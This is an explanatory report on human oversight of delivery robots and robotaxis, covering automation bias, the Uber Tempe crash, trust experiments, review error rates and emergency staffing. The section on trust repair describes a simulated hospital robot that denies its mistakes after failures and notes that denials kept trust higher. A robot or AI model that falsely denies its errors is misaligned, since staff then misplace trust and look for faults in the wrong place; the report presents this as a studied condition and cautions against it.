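Some operators rely on a person to watch the robot and step in before it makes a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this often works badly. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which are usually the hardest. People then lose their skills because they rarely practise, yet they have to take over in the worst conditions. A more reliable machine gives its supervisors even less practice, so they may need more training.

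Attention is another problem. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report an occasional double step. Within half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of the double steps than at the start. A porter who watches a hospital robot drive along empty corridors has a similar task, and may have to do it for a whole shift.

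Automation bias can also make people miss errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. The gauges gave both groups the information they needed. When the computer failed to give an alert, students who had it responded correctly to only 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without it.

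These weaknesses combined in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself at night hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to act.

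The safety driver was looking down at a phone for most of those seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate safety planning and for doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber relied on the driver as its last protection, but it had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown a driver using a phone.

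Remote work also becomes harder when one person supervises several robots. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) raises the unanswered question of how many extra people a service needs when one vehicle takes up a supervisor's full attention. At Serve Robotics, one person covers four pavement robots, so when one needs close guidance, nobody is watching the other three. Afterwards, the supervisor must work out what those three have been doing, which takes time and can lead to mistakes.

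In the *ROADS* experiment, 23 people handled up to four simultaneous requests from simulated vehicles at road works. Of the ways to instruct a vehicle, participants preferred planning its path, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide its trajectory. A limit on robots per person is therefore of little use unless it also accounts for the task and the supervisor's interface.

*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) had pairs of people direct a simulated ground robot and drone in a search for a radiation source. Some pairs sat together and shared an interface, some shared one from separate places, and some sat together with an interface each. The researchers recorded speed, collisions, false detections and each person's physiological signals. The physiological signals matter because a pair might finish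 sooner only by working under more strain than people could bear for a full shift.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while the combination showed more promise in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text.

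Whether combining people and AI improved accuracy depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they reached 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another experiment, people identified birds in pictures correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to rely on the AI.

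These experiments are relevant to a remote assistant who approves a robot's decisions, although they mostly took place on screens, without robots. They do not cover a porter pushing a robot out of a doorway. Routine approval may make the service worse if the robot chooses paths better than the assistant does, but asking the assistant for help with an unusual scene should improve the service if the assistant is better at interpreting it.

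### When does checking every decision pay off?

A person who reviews every decision changes the number of errors in two ways. The reviewer catches some of the robot's mistakes but also overrules some of its correct decisions:

error rate after review = robot's error rate × share missed + robot's success rate × share spoiled

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the errors and spoils one in 2,000 correct decisions. Both figures are invented, but they describe a careful person. The results for a million decisions are:

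| Robot's own error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 495 | 2,495 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 700 |
| 1 in 1,600 | 625 | 500 | 500 | 625 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 500 | 520 |

Human review lowers the error rate of a robot that errs once in 1,000 decisions to about 0.7 in 1,000. The same reviewer raises the error rate of a robot that errs once in 10,000 decisions to about 5 in 10,000. The break-even point is about one error in 1,600 decisions. If the robot errs less often than that, the reviewer introduces more errors than they catch.

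A reviewer would probably catch fewer than 80% of a very reliable robot's errors. If each review takes 30 seconds, a person can complete 900 in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. If the robot makes one error in 10,000 decisions, the reviewer sees a real error about once every 11 shifts, and Mackworth's experiment and automation bias suggest that many people would miss it. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, review helps only when the robot errs more than about once in 800 decisions.

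The calculation also treats every error as equally serious. Suppose the reviewer's mistakes only make the robot wait unnecessarily, while the robot's mistakes can injure someone. If an average robot error does ten times as much harm as an average reviewer error, review is worthwhile unless the robot errs less than about once in 16,000 decisions. A hospital might therefore have a person approve every release of a dangerous medicine, but not every turn in a corridor.

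Human review can reduce total errors when the robot asks for it, because the person then sees mainly the difficult decisions. Suppose the robot that would make 100 errors in a million decisions by itself asks for help with 1% of them, including 70 of the 100 it would get wrong. The reviewer sees 10,000 decisions, prevents 56 errors and spoils about five correct decisions. Total errors fall from 100 to about 49, whereas reviewing every decision raised them to 520. Without help, the robot would have got seven in 1,000 of the decisions it asked about wrong, well above the break-even point.

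Difficult decisions are often difficult for people too, as the answer in Austin suggests. In this example, the reviewer could wrongly change up to about one in 180 correct decisions before the help became useless. That allows for much more human error than routine review does.

The benefit of human review depends on whether the robot refers the decisions it is likely to get wrong. If it chose the same 1% of decisions at random, they would include only about one of its 100 errors, and the reviewer would do slightly more harm than good. Even in the better case, 30 errors remain because the robot did not rate those decisions as uncertain. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 made this kind of error.

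An operator can measure these rates by mixing recorded situations with known answers into its assistants' work and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they spoil. Waymo already trains its assistants on recorded events and checks whether their answers are correct, according to its letter to Markey, so it could probably do this calculation with real figures.

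## Does human oversight make people trust robots more?

Direct tests of this question have had conflicting results. Most concern self-driving buses, and depending on the test, having an employee on board made people much more willing to ride, made no difference or made them less willing. There is clearer evidence that people lose confidence in a robot when they see it fail and regain most of it when they see it succeed. More trust is not always better, though, because people sometimes rely on robots that haven't proved reliable.

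### What researchers mean by trust

A nurse may distrust a hospital robot and still send it to the pharmacy because nobody else is free to go. Researchers therefore measure how much people say they trust a robot separately from how they use it, and compare both with how reliable the robot is.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Stated trust | People rate their agreement with sentences such as "I can trust such a vehicle" |
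| Willingness to use | People say whether they would use the robot, or choose between the robot and an alternative |
| Calibrated trust | Researchers compare people's trust or choices with the robot's actual success rate |

The sentence in the table comes from *A simple model for complex technology* (Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker, 2025), a June 2025 survey of 1,250 Norwegians about shared self-driving vehicles. The survey measured willingness to use them with statements such as "I will start using this service once it becomes available". Trust, usefulness and comfort with sharing the vehicle each influenced this intention separately, and usefulness had the strongest influence. Even if a supervisor made passengers trust a bus completely, it would not fill up if it didn't go where people needed to go.

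Calibrated trust is harder to measure because researchers have to know how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a hospital robot brings the right medicine 95% of the time. A nurse who expects roughly that success rate will keep checking the drawer. A nurse who expects perfection may stop checking, and one who expects constant mistakes will walk to the pharmacy instead.

People's stated trust can also differ from how they act. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) led 42 students to trust an automated car either too much or too little, then showed them situations in which a driver might have to take over. Both groups soon adjusted their stated trust to the car's accuracy, but the students who had started with too much trust still went along with the car more often.

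### What a failure does to trust

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people watch online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

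Each participant first saw one of 11 videos. The table shows how much the average score changed afterwards.

| What the robot did | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
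| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | Not applicable | +1.31 |

Only about 30 people watched each video, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the overall difference among the five failures just missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence after they corrected for running several tests. The gap between videos ending in failure and those ending in success was much clearer, at 2.76 points.

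All participants then watched two more successes, after which 95% bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. The robot did not apologize or explain anything. People whose first video had ended in failure still averaged slightly lower than the others (3.88 versus 4.58).

People seem to have lost more confidence in the robot when it was clumsy than when it chose the wrong object. Of those who saw it throw away the flask, 42% counted this as a success. Judging a robot this way would be dangerous on a hospital ward. Staff would notice a dropped box of tablets and pick it up, but they may still trust a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong tablets, so a nurse should check the label however well the robot seems to work.

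### Explaining, apologizing and denying

What a robot says after a failure may also affect people's trust in it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated hospital robot that completed 75% of its deliveries. In each of 60 rounds, participants either sent the robot off alone or steered it from a screen, and then did a counting task that represented sorting medicines. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, gave a long one with a remedy, apologized and promised to do better, or denied having made a mistake.

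The researchers used participants' choices to estimate whether each person's trust was high or low, and how likely each event was to change it. The trust estimates rose and fell with the trust ratings participants gave after each round.

| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| It failed and denied a mistake | 88% | 0% |
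| It failed and explained briefly | 83% | 0% |
| It failed and explained at length | 74% | 10% |
| It failed, apologized and promised | 67% | 4% |
| The participant steered it | 14% | 0% |

A long explanation repaired lost trust better than the other messages, but less than half as well as a successful delivery did. People with low trust sent the robot off alone only about half the time. When they steered it themselves, they did not see it succeed alone, and their trust never recovered. A hospital that has staff steer the robot after a failure may therefore keep deliveries going without restoring trust in it.

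For a long series of simple deliveries, the estimates imply that people would be in the high-trust state about 73% of the time with a robot that always denied its mistakes, and about 51% with one that always apologized. But that trust would have been misplaced. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100 and steering the robot earned 30:

average points for sending the robot alone = 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5

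Participants would have scored more by steering every time, unless the robot succeeded in at least 87% of its deliveries. People with high trust still let it work alone on all simple deliveries and 91% of complicated ones. The scoring left out the effort of steering, which may explain some of these choices.

The estimates come from only 16 people, so a larger trial could easily change the order of the four messages. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that shift blame away from a robot at fault. Hospitals also have a practical reason to avoid them, because staff who believe a false denial will look for the fault in the wrong place.

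### When a person steps in after a failure

Hotels and restaurants can also send an employee to put things right after a robot fails. Much of the research on this uses written scenarios, in which people imagine a failure instead of experiencing one.

In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (2010), Lee, Kiesler and colleagues asked 317 people about a robot fetching a can of Coke for a customer. On a five-point scale, trust in the robot averaged 3.81 when it brought the Coke and 2.86 when it brought Sprite and did nothing about the mistake. Satisfaction with the service fell much further, from 4.64 to 2.16.

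An advance warning that the robot might find it hard to tell the cans apart raised trust after the mistake from 2.73 to 3.01. Apologizing, giving the drink away or offering to try again made no statistically significant difference to trust. But an offer to try again raised participants' estimates of how likely the customer was to use the service again from 2.66 to 3.12, and an apology raised them to 3.06.

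In *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, Choi, Mattila and Bolton compared how well robots and people make up for service failures. They surveyed 6,517 Americans about imagined failures in restaurants and hotels, according to China Business Knowledge, a publication of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school. A humanoid robot could restore satisfaction by itself with a sincere apology and an explanation. The same words did not work for a robot that did not look human, and having a person step in helped reduce dissatisfaction.

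This evidence comes closest to showing that human help improves how customers see a service robot. Most delivery robots do little more than carry things, so a waiter should probably apologize for their mistakes. However, the questionnaires measured satisfaction rather than trust, and a guest who is pleased with the waiter may still not want the robot to serve them again.

*The robot saw it coming* (Merdin-Uygur and Ozturkcan, 2024) reports two online experiments in which people viewed a robot less favourably, and were less willing to engage with it, when it failed by itself than when it failed because somebody physically interfered with it. Passers-by who see a stopped robot but not the person who blocked it may therefore blame the robot.

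### The same vehicle with and without a supervisor

The most direct way to test whether human oversight increases trust is to describe the same robot with and without a human supervisor, as researchers have done for self-driving buses.

*Transit user perceptions of driverless buses* (Dong, DiScenna and Guerra, 2019) surveyed 891 members of the University of Pennsylvania's transit-pass programme. Two-thirds were willing to ride in a driverless bus if an employee was on board to monitor it and help passengers, but only 13% would ride without one.

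*Taking the self-driving bus* found that people were less likely to choose a self-driving bus if it had a steward on board. In the study, 282 people in the Netherlands and Germany chose between imagined trips on self-driving and ordinary buses. They may have taken the steward as a sign that the bus was not ready, or they may have disliked being watched, but the result does not show which.

The largest of these tests found no effect. *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* (2025) randomly assigned 1,902 Norwegians to be shown a small self-driving bus with or without a steward. Acceptance, a combined measure of trust, usefulness, safety and other attitudes, was practically the same in both groups. Even anxious people did not clearly prefer the steward. With about 950 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of an eighth of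 a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small.

Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. The people in Philadelphia apparently considered the bus both with and without an employee, which draws attention to the difference, while each Norwegian saw only one version. The Norwegians may also have assumed that a control room was supervising the empty bus, as the researchers suggest. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of supervision and did not test reactions to an unsupervised bus. Norwegians also tend to trust their authorities, and the Norwegian survey dates from 2022, several years after the one in Philadelphia.

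In the Norwegian survey of June 2025, some participants read that no driver would be on board, and others read that they could easily notify someone if they felt unsafe. The two groups felt about equally comfortable sharing the vehicle. But the descriptions also differed in other ways, such as whether the vehicle resembled a car or a small bus, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of having someone to contact.

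Remote supervision has less evidence behind it. Pan, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services*, asked 580 people about self-driving taxis with a safety operator either in the car or working remotely. People who trusted safety operators tended to see the service as less risky, and people who saw less risk were more willing to use it. This is a correlation, and people who trust operators may be more trusting in general. Ease of use mattered most to people's intention to use taxis with an operator on board, while other people's opinions and the quality of roads and communications mattered more for taxis with a remote operator.

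Innovation Salzburg describes an Austrian trial in which 16 passengers rode in shuttles monitored only by a supervisor in a control centre. The rides included a disruptive fellow passenger and a simulated technical failure. The passengers generally felt safe, but none rode with a steward for comparison, and people who volunteer for such a trial may be less nervous than most.

McKinsey's *Remote driving gains traction* reports a 2024 survey of about 1,500 people, in which 43% said they felt safer with remote driving and 34% with autonomous driving. More people also expected a remote driver to handle emergencies well, though collisions by Tesla's remote drivers suggest they may be wrong. The survey was about remote drivers who steer the car, so it does not show how people feel about a remote person who only gives advice.

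None of these tests involved a hospital, hotel or restaurant robot. The results for buses may not carry over, because a bus passenger depends on the vehicle for their safety, while a hotel guest is only waiting for a delivery. A hospital could test its own robots by telling some wards that a porter is on call and others that the robot works alone, while keeping the service the same. It should then ask nurses whether they trust the robot, and count how often they send it and how often they check what it brings.

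### What riders and non-riders say

General surveys show how much distrust a driverless service starts with, but they cannot show whether a supervisor would change people's minds. In the 2025 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and about six in ten were afraid to, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. A year earlier, 9% had said they would trust one.

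Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, reports that AAA surveyed 888 adults with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so the rise from 9% to 13% could be chance. In the survey, 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. This figure does not show how many of them would change their minds if an employee came along.

People who have ridden in a robotaxi are much more confident. J.D. Power (2024), a market-research company, measured confidence in fully automated vehicles in three groups of Americans:

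- 76% among people who had ridden in a robotaxi;
- 34% among people who had not, but lived in a city with robotaxis;
- 20% among the general population without such a ride.

The ride probably accounts for only part of the gap. Confident people are more likely to book a robotaxi, and those who had a frightening trip may not book another. To separate these effects, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride, and preferably offer the ride to some of them at random.

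Between 2019 and 2025, U.S. drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*). Malfunctions were their most common concern at every level of automation. This suggests that companies should tell passengers what happens when the car fails and who will help them, instead of only assuring them that it is safe. General assurances seem to have little effect. When Aasvik and colleagues told some Norwegians that the authorities had approved the vehicles and considered them safe, trust rose by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

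### When people trust a robot too much

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in by, although half of them had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier. People may have assumed that a robot in a building during a fire must be there for a purpose, and given that more weight than how well it had performed.

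A robot's apparent job can also mislead people. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth and colleagues placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot carried food and appeared to belong to a delivery company, which did not exist, 16 of 21 let it in. A hotel that uses delivery robots should therefore give its staff a way to check that a robot at the door is one of its own.

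Human supervision can add to this problem by falsely reassuring people. The phrase "monitored by our staff" is true whether one person watches three robots or 40. A person who divides their attention equally among 40 robots watches each one for 90 seconds an hour. A guest who reads the phrase may think someone is watching the whole trip, and a nurse may check the drawer less carefully because somebody else seems to be responsible.

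A supervisor who is present may still not be paying attention, like the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Adding a second person may not help. Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that when the computer failed to warn of problems in a simulated flight, two-person crews missed about as many as people working alone.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies can therefore make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame to whoever was supposed to be watching. Green wrote about software that helps officials make decisions, but his argument also applies to a porter who is responsible for 40 robots and has no time to watch any of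 them. The argument is weaker for a porter who restarts stopped robots, because anyone can see whether a robot is moving again.

### When the remote helpers became news

In February 2026, a Waymo executive's Senate testimony drew public attention to the company's remote assistants in the Philippines, and politicians from both parties objected. Waymo had described the assistants' work publicly in 2024, but many people had not heard of them.

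The objections do not show whether passengers lost trust. Waymo kept adding cars afterwards, but the news may have discouraged some people from trying a robotaxi. J.D. Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* added questions about remote support in 2026. The answers will be easier to interpret if the study separates people who already knew about the helpers from those who learned of them in the survey.

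It would be reasonable for people to trust the software somewhat less once they learn that a person is helping it. In the videos that Violette and colleagues used, a person was steering the robot arm the whole time, and the participants did not know. If they had known, each success would have been better evidence of that person's skill than of the robot's. A passenger whose car finds its way round a blocked street may also give the software credit for an assistant's advice. Learning about the assistant could justifiably make the passenger trust the software less and the service more.

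Passengers would need to know how quickly the helpers answer and how often they help to judge this for themselves, but the companies refused to give Senator Markey those figures. A company that advertises human support but keeps them secret is asking passengers to trust its helpers without knowing how much the cars depend on them.

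## How many people should a robot service keep, and in which jobs?

An operator often doesn't need a person beside each robot, but it does need people to recover stopped robots, look after customers and do the urgent work by hand when the whole fleet fails. The number it needs depends on the worst day the service has to get through, rather than an average one. If it keeps too few, police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers end up doing part of its work at public expense.

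### The case for fewer people

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence for taking the driver out of the car. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at about three such crashes instead of 58. The reduction for crashes causing any injury was 82%.

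The company counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police reports from the same counties, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because about a third of them are not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the human figure for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

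Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

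About half of the Waymos in those crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Teoh and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other companies or for cities Waymo has not entered.

A weaker criticism relies on citywide totals. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But Waymo drove only 6.5 million driverless miles in Phoenix in 2023, while people drive about 25 billion miles a year there, so even perfect robotaxis could have had little effect on the total. The article makes a stronger argument that robotaxis add traffic if they draw passengers from buses and trains, so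 a lower crash rate per mile could still mean more crashes.

Robots also save wages, especially at night. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. But most of the saving comes from removing the driver, and cutting the remote team saves little more. Suppose Waymo has 70 remote assistants working at all hours and each costs $24 an hour, the wage that Kim and colleagues used for delivery robots. At 400,000 trips a week, the assistants would cost about 71 cents a trip. A driver paid the same wage who spends half an hour on each trip would cost $12 a trip. Doubling the remote team would therefore reduce the saving by only about 6%.

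Waymo's crash record shows that its cars can operate without a driver. But the cars had support from remote assistants and roadside crews, so the record can't be used to judge how the cars would perform without them.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Waymo's comparison excludes freeway driving and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. A crash in October 2025 seems to be excluded for both reasons. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

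Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes this crash in a review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers' mistakes caused most of them, and in 48 another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious, such as stopping where it should have kept moving. A remote assistant or a roadside crew can help with such mistakes if they are quick enough, but two minutes gives them very little time.

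A car can also do harm without crashing. On March 1, 2026, a gunman in Austin killed three people and injured others. The Austin Chronicle reported that about eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route.

CNN collected hundreds of incidents from government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos. In some, Waymos entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or got in the way of emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). CNN also examined about 1,200 Waymo crashes. According to Head Topics' Spanish summary, the Waymo was not at fault in most of them, and none of the crashes that a Waymo appeared to have caused led to a serious injury.

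Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, and we can't calculate a rate from a collection of incidents to check it. But the people who have to deal with these incidents are often not the passengers who benefit from the uneventful rides.

### Who pays when there are too few people

Sleeping passengers are a good example. A taxi driver can shake a passenger awake in seconds, but a remote assistant can only talk through the car's speakers and look through its camera. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require a call to 911. Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack if the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. An ambulance commander said in the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi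 riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) that only about 3% of the passengers needed to go to hospital.

The assistants are right to call for help, because about three of the 99 passengers needed a hospital and nobody watching a screen could be sure which three. But the other 96 or so only needed someone to open the door and wake them, and a city crew did that.

Stuck cars take up public employees' time too. In San Francisco, firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it releases the controls and a firefighter drives it away. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb, wants every company to use the same procedure, because a crew on its way to an emergency has no time to look up which car it is dealing with.

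Waymo sometimes asks for this help itself. TechCrunch obtained a recording in which a Waymo employee told a dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned all the traffic around but the company's car could not turn. The employee wanted officers to drive it away, according to The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026). TechCrunch documented six cases in which emergency workers had to step in. According to Machine Herald (2026), nobody has published a total for all of Waymo's cities.

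Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about Waymo's traffic jams, says local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. A company has less reason to hire a roadside crew if the fire department will come for free.

Waymo says it has cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half. A cut of that size from Austin's early rate would still leave about one call every five or six days in that city. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that the company also has a team in the United States that works with emergency crews, and that it changed some of its policies and expanded its training for crews after the San Francisco blackout. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argues that a robotaxi can be safer in a medical emergency than a taxi whose driver does not know what to do. One passenger, Ditto Kasendar, slept in a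 Waymo for nearly an hour after his trip ended, until firefighters woke him. He said the experience made him more likely to use the service.

Cities could recover the cost by charging companies, but a fee for every 911 call would give an assistant a reason to hesitate when a passenger really is ill. It would be safer to charge companies for moving their cars and leave medical calls free. If needless medical calls stayed common, a city could instead require the company to keep its own staff near the busiest late-night areas. They could reach a sleeping passenger at about the same time as the ambulance and send it back.

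### Four ways to staff a service

The costs below again assume $24 an hour for everyone and leave out vehicles, equipment and training.

| Who helps | Response time | Cost | What they cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site attendant, one for 20 robots | A few minutes' walk | $1.20 per robot per hour | Broken parts; many robots stuck on different floors |
| Shared remote team | Seconds, or minutes when requests pile up | $0.56 per vehicle per hour with 43 vehicles each; $6 with four | A lost connection; anything that needs hands |
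| Field crew | Half an hour to several hours | $24 for a one-hour recovery | Urgent cases; blocked roads; many robots at once |
| Ordinary staff who can do the robot's job | At once, if they are free | Practice time, and the work they put off | Repairs; an outage that lasts for days |

The field crew's times are based on how long San Francisco waited for Waymo's crew during the blackout and for tow trucks on July 4.

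An attendant costs about twice as much per robot as Waymo's remote team does per car, but can still work when the network is down. The extra 64 cents an hour is probably worth it for a hospital or hotel.

A restaurant may not need to hire anyone extra if it keeps enough waiters to get through a busy dinner without the robot and one waiter on each shift knows how to restart it.

A robotaxi company has no ordinary staff who could take over its trips, so passengers have to find a bus or another taxi. The company still has to get its cars out of the way, and for that it needs either larger field crews than an indoor service does or cars that can park without help.

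### When all of a hospital's robots stop

Suppose a hospital has 20 delivery robots, each making 40 deliveries in a 12-hour day, and a network fault stops them all at nine in the morning. All the figures in this example are invented, and a real hospital would use its own. Together the robots make 800 deliveries a day, or about 67 an hour. If a porter needs 12 minutes to carry one item and return, replacing the robots trip for trip would take 14 porters, which is more than most hospitals that bought robots to save on porters have to spare.

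The hospital can manage with far fewer if it decides in advance what can wait.

| Deliveries | Time limit | Number a day | How they travel | Porters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doses of antibiotics, emergency medicines, urgent blood samples | 30 minutes | 60, up to 10 an hour | One item per trip | 2 |
| Routine medicines and samples | 2 hours | 240 | By trolley, eight deliveries in a 40-minute round | 2 |
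| Linen, stock and waste | Next day | 500 | They wait; from the second day, by trolley | 0, then 4 |

Four porters are enough for the first day. One can be the attendant, who is free because the robots aren't moving, and the other three can come from patient transport and the storeroom. Pharmacy staff or nurses should carry controlled drugs, which need a signature at pickup and delivery.

The first job is to empty the stopped robots, because an antibiotic may be sitting in a locked drawer between two floors. The pharmacy needs an offline list of what each robot is carrying and a manual key to the drawers. It also needs a rule for when to start the plan, such as three robots stopping within five minutes. Otherwise staff may spend half an hour waiting for the robots to recover.

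Borrowed porters can probably cover one shift before their own work suffers. On the second day the wards run short of linen and supplies, and the hospital needs eight porters. It should already have an agreement with an agency or a neighbouring hospital to supply them. At $24 an hour, the porters cost $1,152 on the first day and $2,304 on the second.

A power cut is harder to handle, because it may also stop the lifts. Porters would then have to use the stairs, where trolleys are useless. If each urgent trip takes 20 minutes that way, the hospital needs four porters for urgent items in the busiest hour instead of two. A small stock of common emergency medicines on each ward would reduce the number of trips.

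To have four people available on any shift, the hospital might train 12. If a different group of four makes the deliveries by hand for three hours each month, each person practises four times a year. Patients still get their medicines during the practice, which takes 144 hours of work a year and costs about $3,500.

The robots should return gradually. Two could carry linen on one route for a few hours, then half the fleet could carry stock and routine samples, and urgent medicines would come last. The porters should stay until the robots have completed a full shift, since the original fault may remain even if the restart seems to have worked.

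### Drills, extra staff and limits on the fleet

An untested plan may fail over something small, like a missing drawer key. Once a year, the hospital could switch off every robot on a quiet morning and time how long the first urgent medicine takes to reach its ward.

San Francisco wants something similar for robotaxis. In its February 2026 filing, SFMTA asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and revise them as they add cars or enter new areas. If the city asked, companies would also have to join tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined disaster, and exercises with real cars on the road. The law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author have also proposed compulsory simulations.

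The city had good reason to ask for a requirement. On June 8, 2025, six months before the blackout, its dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times and spent 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. A joint exercise that summer might have shown that the line was weak before hundreds of cars stopped. SFMTA also says that companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit.

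Surge staff, the extra people who work during emergencies, have to be ready quickly. In the blackout, the service was suspended less than an hour after requests jumped, so an assistant who needed an hour to get to a desk would have been too late. Customer-support employees who have trained as assistants could switch roles within minutes. For a fireworks show or a forecast storm, a company can schedule more people.

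Field crews are harder to multiply:

crews needed = stuck vehicles × minutes per recovery / minutes allowed

People had to retrieve or move 64 Waymos during the blackout. If each recovery takes 30 minutes and the city allows an hour, one crew can recover two cars. Waymo would then have needed 32 crews if all 64 cars had been stuck at once, and it would need 415 if an earthquake stopped all 829 of its cars in the area. No company will keep that many crews on call, so a fleet of that size is acceptable only if nearly all of its cars can leave the road by themselves.

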